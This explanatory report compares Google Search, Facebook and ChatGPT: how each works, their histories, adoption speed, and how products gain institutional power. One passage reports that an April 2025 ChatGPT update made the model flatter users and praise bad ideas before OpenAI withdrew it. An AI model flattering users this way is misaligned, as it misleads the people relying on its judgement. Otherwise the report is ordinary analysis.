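# Search engines, social networks and AI products: can rapid social change be foreseen or controlled?

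## The products, their makers and the question

Small groups of people started Google Search, Facebook and ChatGPT, which billions of people now use. A search engine finds web pages, a social network passes posts between people, and a chatbot answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is an AI product, a newer kind of service that is built on a large language model or a similar system and that people and firms use directly. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are also AI products.

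Google and Facebook have been around long enough to study. Both began as student projects with public-spirited aims, and within about a decade both were companies with power over what people read, buy and talk about. OpenAI's founders also said they were working for everyone's benefit. Are AI products on the same path? If they are, does knowing the earlier history help anyone foresee what is coming, or change it? The answer depends partly on how the products work.

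### How the products work

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. One program, the crawler, downloads web pages, and others build an index of which words appear on which pages. Finding the pages that match a query is then fairly easy. Putting them in order is harder, because thousands may match and people look at only the first few tens. Google's solution was to treat a link as a vote. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, set out a score they named PageRank. A vote counts for more when it comes from a page with a high score of its own, and for less when that page links to many others. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, then

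PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

where d is a constant, usually 0.85. So a page with a score of 6 and three links adds 0.85 × 6/3 = 1.7 to the score of each page it links to. If it had sixty links, it would add only 0.085 to each. Every score depends on other scores, so the computer starts from guesses and recalculates until the numbers settle. Brin and Page also gave a more intuitive picture: a "random surfer" who keeps clicking links, sometimes gets bored, and jumps to a random page. The more often the surfer would land on a page, the higher its PageRank. Google combined this score with a measure of how well the words on the page, and the words of the links pointing to it, matched the query. Modern search engines use many more signals than that.

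Social networks face a similar problem with posts. Someone who follows a few hundred friends and groups has more new posts waiting than they will ever read. The simplest order is newest first, but Facebook and most of its rivals moved years ago to engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to click, react, comment or keep watching. A statistical model, fitted to records of what this user and others have done, estimates the probability of each action for each post. The company gives each action a weight, and a post's score is found by multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10. A post with a 3 percent chance of a comment and a 10 percent chance of a like scores 0.40. A post with a 0.5 percent chance of a comment and a 30 percent chance of a like scores 0.35, so it appears lower in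 the feed even though the user is three times as likely to like it. Real systems are far more elaborate, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and a small change in them can change what a great many people see.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in a text and gives a probability for every word, or part of a word, that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished. The developers don't write the answers and could not list them in advance. They set the model's numbers by running it over an enormous amount of writing and adjusting it so that the words that really came next become more probable. This makes the model good at continuing text, but it needs further training to become a helpful assistant. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT*, the company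 had human trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model on those. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people ranked alternative answers and further training made the kinds they preferred more likely. Newer chatbots can also search the web, run code and work through long tasks with little supervision, in which case their makers usually call them agents.

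### Where they came from

Larry Page and Sergey Brin met at Stanford University in 1995. By Google's account, they were building a search engine in their dorm rooms the next year, though in Stanford eCorner's *Google History* (2002) Page dated the start of the work to 1995. The US National Science Foundation supported the research, with further money from NASA, the military research agency DARPA and some companies. Brin and Page complained that commercial search firms published few technical details, and they wanted more of the work to be done in universities. In August 1998 Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun, wrote them a check for $100,000. Fleishman (2018) gives the date of incorporation as September 4, 1998. By early 2002 Google had almost 400 staff. Its parent company, Alphabet, had 190,167 employees in September 2025, according to Alphabet (2025). Xinhua's *Alphabet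 reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Alphabet's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $127.58 billion.

Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook as a site for students at Harvard, launched it in February 2004 and ran it with four fellow students, Eduardo Saverin, Dustin Moskovitz, Andrew McCollum and Chris Hughes. It spread to other universities, then to high schools, and in September 2006 the company opened it to anyone aged 13 or over with an email address. The company, now named Meta, also owns Instagram and WhatsApp. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports 66,775 employees, quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion and an average of 3.64 billion people a day using at least one of its apps.

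ChatGPT began differently, in an organization that was already seven years old. Nine researchers and engineers, including Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, set up OpenAI in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Several hundred people worked there when ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, but the launch was modest. OpenAI (2022) offered the chatbot free as a research preview, to collect feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Altman, by then the chief executive, called it an "early demo of what's possible" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*), though he also expected talking to computers in plain language to become a big deal.

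OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The actual number of people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which OpenAI and outside researchers acknowledged that someone who has several accounts, or who visits from several devices without logging in, can be counted more than once. OpenAI's staff is small for an audience of that size. Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026), an organization chart for the news site The Information, shows roughly 4,500 employees as of July, about a fifteenth of Meta's number. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the company planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Investors have reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

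Some of the older companies also make the new AI products, which complicates any comparison between old and new. Google makes Gemini, and Xinhua reports that the Gemini app has reached 1 billion users. Meta launched an AI agent, Muse, in August 2026, and Veiga reports that it has more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada. So for some AI products the question is what happens when an already powerful company adds a chatbot, and the story of a few students starting a company in a dorm room is not much of a guide to that.

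### Three senses of "public interest"

People often say these products began in the public interest. The phrase has at least three meanings, which soon lead to different conclusions when applied to real organizations.

It can refer to a company's stated mission. Google's is "to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful". Facebook's, for many years, was to make the world "more open and connected". OpenAI's founders wrote that they wanted to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", in a release republished in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). A mission is easy to write and revise. Facebook changed its wording in 2017, and in the company's results for the third quarter of 2026, Zuckerberg described the current aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone" (Meta, 2026). The founders may have been sincere, but nearly every large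 technology company has a sentence of this kind, so we can infer very little from it about what the company will do.

A stricter meaning is a good that somebody runs for everyone without seeking profit. The clearest case is Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started in January 2001. A nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, has run it since 2003. Volunteers write the articles, donations pay most of the bills, the site carries no commercial ads, and anyone may copy the text under a free license. Wikipedia is also one of the most visited websites in the world, which shows that a product can reach that size without investors and advertisers.

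Google has failed this stricter test since it was incorporated, though the Stanford prototype came fairly close to passing. Facebook was a business almost from the start. OpenAI is harder to classify. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit, free of any need to make money for investors. They encouraged staff to share their work openly and promised to share any patents with the world, The Next Web reported at the time. OpenAI changed its structure before ChatGPT existed and again afterward. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), it announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Someone judging OpenAI by its legal form in 2015 would have grouped it with Wikipedia, but few people would do so now.

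"Public interest technology" is also the name of a professional field. Its engineers, designers and data scientists work for governments, charities or universities, where they might repair a failing benefits website or test whether a hiring program discriminates. The Ford Foundation and the think tank New America have promoted the field in the United States, using public interest law as their model. None of the four organizations is an example of it. Wikipedia comes closest in spirit, but its writers are volunteers, and most of them aren't technologists. The field includes outside researchers who audit Google's results, but not Google's own search engineers.

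This report uses the first meaning because it is the only one that fits search engines, social networks and AI products. "Public-interest technology", with a hyphen, will therefore mean a product that is offered to everyone and that its makers say serves the public. That claim may be wrong, and knowing whether the makers seek a profit is not enough to judge it.

### Foreseeing and controlling

Whether anyone could have foreseen a social change and whether anyone could have stopped it are different questions, though people tend to confuse them. A forecaster may be right about a change but have no influence over it, and a company may fix in a week a problem that none of its staff predicted.

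Foreseeing an effect may mean knowing what sort of effect will come, how large it will be, or when it will come. In 2015 OpenAI's founders had some idea of the sort of effects to expect from AI, but said they did not know how large those effects would be. In a passage quoted by The Next Web, they wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Control may mean creator control or public control. Creator control is the ability of a product's founders or company to steer its effects, which takes more than owning the company. Public control is the ability of users, courts, legislatures and regulators to change the product or what it does.

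Since an effect may be foreseen or not, and controlled or not, there are four combinations.

Brin and Page foresaw a problem with web search and controlled it. They expected a full index of the web to pass a billion documents by 2000 and saw that junk would bury the useful pages unless ranking improved, so they built PageRank. Google announced an index of a billion web addresses in June 2000, and the ranking still worked. This is about as easy as such cases get, because the problem lay inside a product the founders ran themselves and solving it benefited both them and their users.

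*Foreseen and not controlled.* In the same paper, Google's founders warned that advertising would bias search engines against their users. Google took up advertising anyway, and its parent company, Alphabet, reported that Google advertising brought in $74.2 billion of its $102.3 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. How much bias followed would take longer to explain, but the founders clearly did not keep their company away from the incentive.

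In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI had not foreseen the problem from its tests before release, but brought it under control by withdrawing the update within days. It could do this because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

Facebook's effects on teenagers were neither foreseen nor controlled. The students who launched it in 2004 made it for other college students, and no thirteen-year-olds were on it then. In August 2026, more than twenty years later, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, Veiga reports. Meta agreed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in accounts suited to their age. People still argue about how large the harm is, and it is too early to know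 whether the new rules will work.

Which combination a case belongs to depends on the date and on whom one asks. In 2004, when Facebook was a Harvard student directory, few people would have had reason to worry about what it might do to children. By the late 2010s researchers were publishing warnings about teenagers and social media, so the same case had moved from the fourth combination to the second. By then, nobody had both the power to act on the warnings and a reason to do so.

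## What it means for a technology to reshape society quickly

When Facebook turned ten in February 2014, a few years before the warnings about teenagers, 73 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 were already using it, according to Pew Research Center figures in the Benton Institute's *6 new facts about Facebook*. A technology that spreads quickly leaves little time to notice its effects before most people rely on it, so speed affects how well society can foresee or control those effects. But "fast" can mean different things, and people who call AI the fastest technology in history often mean something quite modest.

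### Four ways to measure speed

Sign-ups are the easiest thing to count. They measure how many people have opened an account, downloaded an app or tried the product. This is close to adoption, the share of people who use a technology at all. Companies like to announce running totals of sign-ups, partly because the totals never fall. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and forgot about it is still counted.

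Regular use is the number of people who return every day or week. Intensity is how much they use the product, measured in hours or as a share of their work.

Changes to institutions are the hardest to measure and matter most for this report. Even if all its pupils use chatbots, a school hasn't changed in this sense until it revises something in response, such as its exams. This slower process is called diffusion, and it has no direct measure. One rough test is to imagine that a product disappeared overnight and ask what people would have to reorganize. Without search engines, many shops would have to replace their main way of finding customers, while losing most phone games would require little reorganization.

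Economists often describe the spread of a product with the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched-out S:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

N(t) is the number of users at time t, and K is the number of people who will eventually use the product. The growth rate, r, sets how steep the curve is. The midpoint, t0, is when half of those people have joined and growth is fastest. The constant e is about 2.718. At the start, the number of users grows by nearly the same percentage each month. Later, fewer people are left to join, and the curve flattens.

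Two apps can have identical user growth but take up very different amounts of people's time. Suppose a messaging app and a weather app each have a ceiling of 100 million users, a growth rate of 1.5 per year and a midpoint three years after launch. Both have 4.7 million users after one year, 50 million after three and 95 million after five. If users spend five hours a week on the messaging app and half an hour on the weather app, then after five years people spend about 476 million hours a week on the messaging app and 48 million on the weather app.

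The curve also predicts poorly when a product is new. Suppose a third app has the same growth rate as the others, but a ceiling of a billion users and a midpoint about a year and a half later. It has 5.0 million users after one year, about the same as the others, and 668 million after five. A forecaster with a year of data could easily be wrong by a factor of seven about how large the app would get.

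Real technologies follow the logistic curve only roughly. Television in the United States fit it quite well. According to the US Census Bureau's table *Selected Communications Media* (2003), 9 percent of households had a television in 1950, 56 percent in 1954 and 87 percent in 1960, and the share then rose slowly to 98 percent. The telephone did not fit well, because a logistic curve can't go down and many families gave up their telephones in the Depression. The share of households with one fell from 42 percent in 1929 to 31 percent in 1933.

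### User counts, and the 100 million claim

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines a weekly user as someone who sent ChatGPT a message in the previous seven days, which is an undemanding measure of regular use. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion. Weekly users therefore doubled in eight months, then took almost a year to grow by half. Growth may be slowing toward a ceiling, but nobody knows yet where that ceiling is. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, and it got the timing wrong by about seven months despite having the best data in the world on this question.

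ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million of them, or about one in twelve, pay for it. These figures come from *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 item on the Chinese news site DoNews that cites Bloomberg.

Google's Gemini app reached a billion monthly active users in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). It had 950 million a month earlier (IANS, *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users*, 2026) and had gained 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). A person who opens an app once a month counts in a monthly figure but usually not in a weekly one, so Gemini's billion is a smaller achievement than ChatGPT's weekly billion. Meta's figure for its agent, Muse, is a number of accounts, so it is not directly comparable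 with either.

The most repeated claim about how fast AI has spread is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. It comes from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, who estimated in early February 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) spread the estimate worldwide. UBS used data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Gizmodo reported that the bank's estimate for December was 57 million.

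The programmer Simon Willison doubted the number because Similarweb relies partly on data from browser extensions. He put more trust in a press report where two people who knew the figures reported more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day (Willison, 2023). Those figures would still be remarkable for a two-month-old product.

The phone game Pokémon GO grew faster than ChatGPT. It reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users and Facebook took more than four years (1,608 days). *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Korzekwa, 2023) traced the claim that ChatGPT had set a record to a UBS analyst, who said the bank could not remember an app growing at such a pace. News outlets then reported that no app ever had.

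UBS estimated how many people used ChatGPT at least once in January. It also estimated an average of 13 million visitors a day, which implies that the average visitor came on about four days that month. By comparison, 64 percent of Facebook's American adult users visited the site daily around its tenth birthday. The two figures come from different methods, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

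### Five technologies on the same measure

A fairer comparison measures how long it took for about 40 percent of Americans to use each technology at all. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) gives the figures for the personal computer, the internet and generative AI (AI that creates text, images, audio or video on request). The telephone reached 41 percent of households in 1928.

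Facebook can hardly have passed 40 percent of American adults before the end of December 2009. Pew Research Center's *Social media use* reports that 37 percent used any social network in September of that year, and 42 percent did by the end of December. By September 2014, 58 percent used Facebook, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media Update 2014*.

| Technology | Counting from | Years to reach about 40% | Who is counted |
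|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Bell's patent, 1876 | 52 | US households |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | about 12 | US adults under 65 |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | about 5 | People of all ages in the US |
| Facebook | Harvard launch, February 2004 | between 6 and 10 | US adults |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | about 2 | US adults under 65 |

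Generative AI comes out as the fastest to spread by a good margin, but the comparison favors it in a few ways. It is a whole category of products, while Facebook is one website. ChatGPT alone had reached only 28 percent of working-age adults after two years. Television went from 9 to 45 percent of households in three years, even though sets were expensive. The starting dates are also debatable. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts Facebook's time to a billion users at six years, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts it at eight and a half. Both can be right, because Facebook reached a billion users in the autumn of 2012, eight and a half years after its launch at Harvard and six years after it opened to everyone.

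Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, almost entirely because of use outside work. Three years after the IBM PC, 25 percent of workers used a computer for their jobs, and two years after ChatGPT, 27 percent used generative AI for theirs. Outside work, the figures were 5 percent for computers and 34 percent for AI. Price is the obvious explanation, since a family had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer at home, whereas a chatbot is free and runs on a phone they already have.

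### From users to hours

These workplace figures come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who describe their method in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). About 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answer each round of their online survey. Respondents come from a commercial panel of some 15 million people, which is not a random sample, so the researchers set targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, drop careless answers, and weight the rest to match the government's main employment survey. In 1984 that government survey began asking people whether they used a computer for their job. Bick and his colleagues ask the same question with "Generative AI" in place of "a computer", which allows a comparison across forty years.

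People who answer surveys online may be more interested in technology than people who don't. To check for this, the economists compared their results with a Pew survey that selected people by postal address and included some without internet access. In Pew's survey, 27 percent of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT in February 2024. In the economists' survey, 29 percent were using it that August and November. The figures are close, but this is only a rough check because the surveys were months apart and asked different questions.

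The latest round is from May 2026. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives the adoption figures, and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives weekly use and hours.

| US adults aged 18 to 64 | Summer 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at all | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
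| Share of all work hours done with its help | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

(The economists first put adoption in late 2024 at about 40 percent. The version in the journal *Management Science*, also called *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, has 45 percent.)

In the table, three in five adults use AI, but it assists with about one work hour in sixteen. Dividing the assisted hours by the number of weekly users gives an average of roughly 15 percent of each user's work in 2024 and 16 percent in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from new users, and very little from heavier use. The time saved per assisted hour did not rise either, although the models improved greatly over that period. These figures are based on people's own estimates of their time, so small differences mean little, but a large increase would probably have been visible.

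Other evidence suggests that individuals do use AI more over time. In a sample of accounts, OpenAI found that ChatGPT users were sending 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that experienced users use AI for more of their tasks. A steady stream of beginners could keep this increase from showing in the averages.

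The same researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they did with AI. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

Counting firms instead of workers gives a much lower figure. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18 percent of American firms, but 41 percent of workers, were using AI at the end of 2025. If one firm with 500 staff uses AI and nine firms with ten staff each do not, 10 percent of firms use it and up to 85 percent of workers do. Workers also use chatbots that their employers did not choose. The wording of survey questions also affects the figure. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) point out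 that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI in "producing goods or services". The Bureau then widened the question to any business function.

Evidence on how institutions have changed is limited. In an early 2026 Gallup survey, described by Stockton for Tom's Hardware, half of US employees used AI at work, while 21 percent of respondents said it was transforming how work gets done at their workplace. The second figure is more relevant to institutional change, but it is based on opinion, and workers may disagree about what counts as transforming.

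### Two hard cases

Pokémon GO spread about as fast as any technology ever has, but it reshaped society very little. In the summer of 2016, players walked around their towns to catch cartoon creatures on their phones. The game drew a huge number of sign-ups, and for a few weeks people also played it regularly and for many hours. Most of them then stopped. Some parks had trouble with crowds, but no profession, school system or branch of government works differently today because of the game.

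The telephone, by contrast, spread slowly among households. In 1920, 44 years after Bell's patent, only 35 percent of American households had one, and most did not until 1946. But newspapers, railroads, brokers and police departments had reorganized around it long before then, and operating a switchboard had become a common job for young women. A technology can change institutions before most households have it, provided the right organizations adopt it. For the same reason, a few thousand people using AI in a bank or a government ministry might affect society more than a hundred million people using it to find recipes.

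So user counts can overstate or understate how quickly a technology reshapes society. A better test is whether institutions change around it within a few years of its release. Generative AI has spread quickly, but whether it is also reshaping society quickly is a separate question, to which an argument about bottlenecks is directly relevant.

### The case for slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made that argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It has roughly four premises:

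1. A technology changes society when people use it. A better model in a laboratory does nothing by itself.
2. Getting from the laboratory to society takes several stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use the products, and then firms and professions rearrange their work around them.
3. Each stage has its own speed limit. Rearranging work depends on how fast people learn and organizations change, and better AI does little to speed that up.
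4. The slowest stage sets the pace of the whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that transformative effects will take decades, even if the technology improves quickly. They present this as the median outcome but don't give probabilities. They count AI as a "normal" technology, along with major ones such as electricity and the internet.

For example, suppose finding a new drug takes four years and testing it on patients takes eight. An AI that finds the drug in an afternoon would cut the total from twelve years to about eight. Finding drugs even faster would then save almost no time, because testing would still take eight years.

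Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organization, STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still hold that human and organizational change will limit the pace of its effects more than the technology will. They also want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, so that it can absorb harms that aren't prevented. They say that anyone studying drug trials should find the bottleneck and then ask whether regulators could make trials faster. This is a sensible addition, but it weakens the original claim that change will take decades, because the timing is partly a matter of choice if institutions can deliberately speed up.

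### The case for fast effects

One can reject the third premise without believing that a superintelligent AI would simply remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and his co-authors attribute that belief to their opponents, whom they describe as technological determinists.

Earlier technologies such as the telephone and the computer could spread only as people strung wires and bought machines. AI products reach people through phones and laptops they already own, and when a company improves its model, hundreds of millions of users can have the new version the same week. That removes one cause of delay, but not necessarily others, such as the time a hospital takes to change its procedures.

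AI may be able to do part of the work of adapting organizations to its use. A firm that installed computers in the 1980s had to hire programmers and train its staff. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, draft new procedures and teach employees to use them. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said they already hand over whole pieces of work to AI. Old organizations may not need to change at all for AI to spread, if new ones built around it from the start take their customers.

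So far the evidence mostly points to slow change, because hours per user have stayed flat and AI use varies between countries. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that AI use is much higher in the United States than in Europe and is closely tied to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. Europeans can buy much the same products, so what the products can do can't be the main cause of the gap. The link with management is only a correlation, though, and well-run firms may do many things sooner.

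A few observations would help to settle whether AI does the adapting or people and organizations limit the pace of change. If AI does the adapting, the delay between a new ability and its ordinary use at work should shrink with each generation of models, and badly managed firms should start catching up with well-managed ones. The share of work that the average user does with AI should climb well above 16 percent within a year or two. If people and organizations are the limit, AI use should grow smoothly even when a much better model comes out, and jump when an employer or a regulator changes a rule.

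Medical secretaries would be a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise. About 17 percent of them use AI, although a common forecast based on their tasks predicts 61 percent. Equitable Growth points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors as likely reasons for such gaps. If use rises toward the forecast while hospitals keep the same rules, that would be evidence against the premise. If it rises only where hospitals rewrite the rules, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of what was holding it back.

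## How a small team's product becomes a powerful institution

A company has institutional power when it can change the terms on which other people live or work, and they adapt because leaving would be worse. Google has this power over online shops. When it changes how it ranks pages, shops that have never dealt with the company rewrite their websites. The makers of chatbots have little power over the work of medical secretaries, because hospitals still decide how much their secretaries use AI.

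A good test of a company's power is whether it can make its product worse, or charge more for it, and still keep its customers. A large audience doesn't guarantee this. Pokémon GO's players could quit without losing anything, and most of them did. Companies gain this power in five main ways: people want to be where their friends are, the product improves as people use it, phones and browsers make it the default, advertising pays for expansion, and the company buys its rivals.

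### When a user will leave

A simple condition helps in comparing these mechanisms. A user moves to a rival only if

q > b(n_old − n_new) + s

where q is the rival's quality advantage, n_old and n_new are the numbers of the user's contacts on the old service and on the rival, b is the value of one contact, and s is the cost of moving. Suppose we measure all of these in dollars over the coming year.

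Suppose someone has 150 contacts on a social network and 10 on its rival. Each contact is worth $3 a year to them, and moving their photos and finding their groups again would take $20 worth of effort. For switching to be worthwhile within the first year, the rival must otherwise be worth 3 × (150 − 10) + 20 = $440 more to them than the old network. Someone switching search engines has no contacts to lose, and changing a browser setting takes perhaps a dollar's worth of time.

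A chatbot starts out like a search engine, but after two years it may have stored facts about the user's work, kept dozens of projects and gained access to their email and calendar. Setting all of that up again elsewhere might cost $150.

| Product | b | n_old − n_new | s | Advantage the rival needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | $3 | 140 | $20 | $440 |
| Search engine | $0 | none | $1 | $1 |
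| Chatbot, new user | $0 | none | $2 | $2 |
| Chatbot, after two years | $0 | none | $150 | $150 |

A rival that is better by $40 a year would win the search user and the new chatbot user, but not the other two. I made these numbers up, and only their rough order matters.

The condition assumes that people use one service at a time, notice the alternatives and judge their quality correctly, but often they don't. For instance, Similarweb estimates that 95 percent of ChatGPT users also use Google (The Next Web, *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, 2026). People who can try a rival without giving anything up face hardly any of these obstacles to switching.

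### Network effects

Facebook's strongest protection was its larger network, represented by the term b(n_old − n_new). Users may all prefer a rival and still stay, because each is waiting for the others to leave. *Monopoly Power on the Web*, a 2001 study of search engines, borrows the idea of a collective switching cost from the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, and explains that persuading ten connected people to move is more than ten times as hard as persuading one.

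Because of the same term, a network can also empty quickly. If 75 of the 150 contacts in the example leave for the rival, the user has 75 contacts on the old network and 85 on the new one. The advantage needed is then 3 × (75 − 85) + 20 = −$10, so the user would move even if the rival were slightly worse.

MySpace had these network effects and still lost to Facebook. News Corporation bought it in 2005 for $580 million, and for a time in 2006 it was the most visited website in the United States. Facebook passed it there in 2009, and two years later News Corporation sold it for about $35 million. The condition can explain this, because n_old counts only a user's own contacts, not everyone on the service. Facebook opened to one college at a time. A Harvard student in 2004 cared mostly about other Harvard students, and more than half of the undergraduates joined within a month, so for that student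 Facebook was already the bigger network. Students could also join it without leaving MySpace. MySpace also hurt itself with slow pages full of advertisements, which some of its former executives blame on a $900 million advertising deal with Google.

Google+ is the opposite case. Google launched the social network in June 2011 with plenty of money, excellent engineers and hundreds of millions of existing account holders. It later required people to use a Google+ account to comment on YouTube. In October 2018 Google admitted that 90 percent of visits to Google+ lasted less than five seconds, and it closed the consumer version the following April. Google could give people accounts but couldn't make their friends post there, so n_new stayed close to zero.

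Chatbots have only weak network effects so far. A chatbot does not answer a tax question any better when the user's friends have it too. Network effects could grow inside firms, where colleagues share projects and agents, and among developers, who tend to write connections for the most popular products first. But Anthropic published a common standard for such connections, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year, so a tool written for one chatbot can often work with another.

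### Learning from users

A search engine uses people's clicks to improve its rankings. If they click the fourth result, that result may belong higher up. More queries provide data on rarer searches, and better results attract more users, who supply more clicks. Facebook's engagement ranking improves in a similar way, with likes and pauses as training data.

This feedback is real, but its size matters. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to estimate how results improve as data accumulates. They found that the share of results pages on which people click something, their measure of quality, rises with the logarithm of the number of queries. They predict that this share would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if Bing had all of Google's data.

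On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points, roughly 1.1 if Google has about fifteen times as much data as Bing. A newcomer with a thousandth of Bing's data would then be more than three points behind Bing, so lack of data may be a serious problem for a startup even though it hardly explains why Bing trails Google. The economists call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it depends on strong assumptions.

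AI companies also learn from their users. They can see which answers people rate highly, which questions they have to ask again, and which code programmers keep. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the newsletter Interconnects expects this feedback to matter more, and argues that companies that keep their models to themselves could pull ahead by training directly on it. So far, it hasn't protected them much from competitors. Moonshot, a Chinese company with far fewer users than OpenAI, came close to the best American models in October 2026. Developers don't need a billion users to learn a lot from public text, paid experts and problems whose answers a computer can check.

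### Defaults

AltaVista was one of the leading search engines of the late 1990s. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) recalls that Google displaced it, along with HotBot and Lycos, by offering a clean page and better results. With b at zero and s close to zero, a modest advantage in quality was enough to displace them.

No competitor has since displaced Google as Google displaced AltaVista. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. *Monopoly Power on the Web* put it at 1,183 for search engines in AltaVista's day. By 2020 Google handled nearly 90 percent of American searches, and 95 percent of those on mobile devices, while Bing had 6 percent overall, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Google LLC*.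 The overall shares give an index of around 8,100.

One explanation is that Google stayed better than its rivals. Another is that it bought the best positions. Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024) reports that Google paid $26 billion to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Apple's share was an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to The Stack. Google also makes the Chrome browser, where Google Search has been the default since launch, according to *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024).

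Allcott and his colleagues ran an experiment to separate these explanations. In March and April 2024 they recruited Americans who used a desktop or laptop computer, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers 1,461 people who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96 percent of participants used Google for most of their searches. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

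| Group | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Saw instructions about bookmarks | No change |
| Active choice | Picked a default search engine, with instructions for setting it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Default change | Received an offer of $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back | 81% accepted, and 46% of those were still using Bing two months later |
| Switch bonus | Received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then chose freely | At $10, 58% accepted, and 33% of those kept Bing |

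Only 1.2 percent of people chose Bing when all they had to do was select it. In the $10 bonus group, about 19 percent (58 percent times 33 percent) ended up choosing it, though they weren't paid for that final choice. The main difference was that they had used it. In a later survey, 66 percent of the people who had actively kept Bing said it was better than they had expected. So a default protects Google mostly by keeping people from finding out what the alternative is like.

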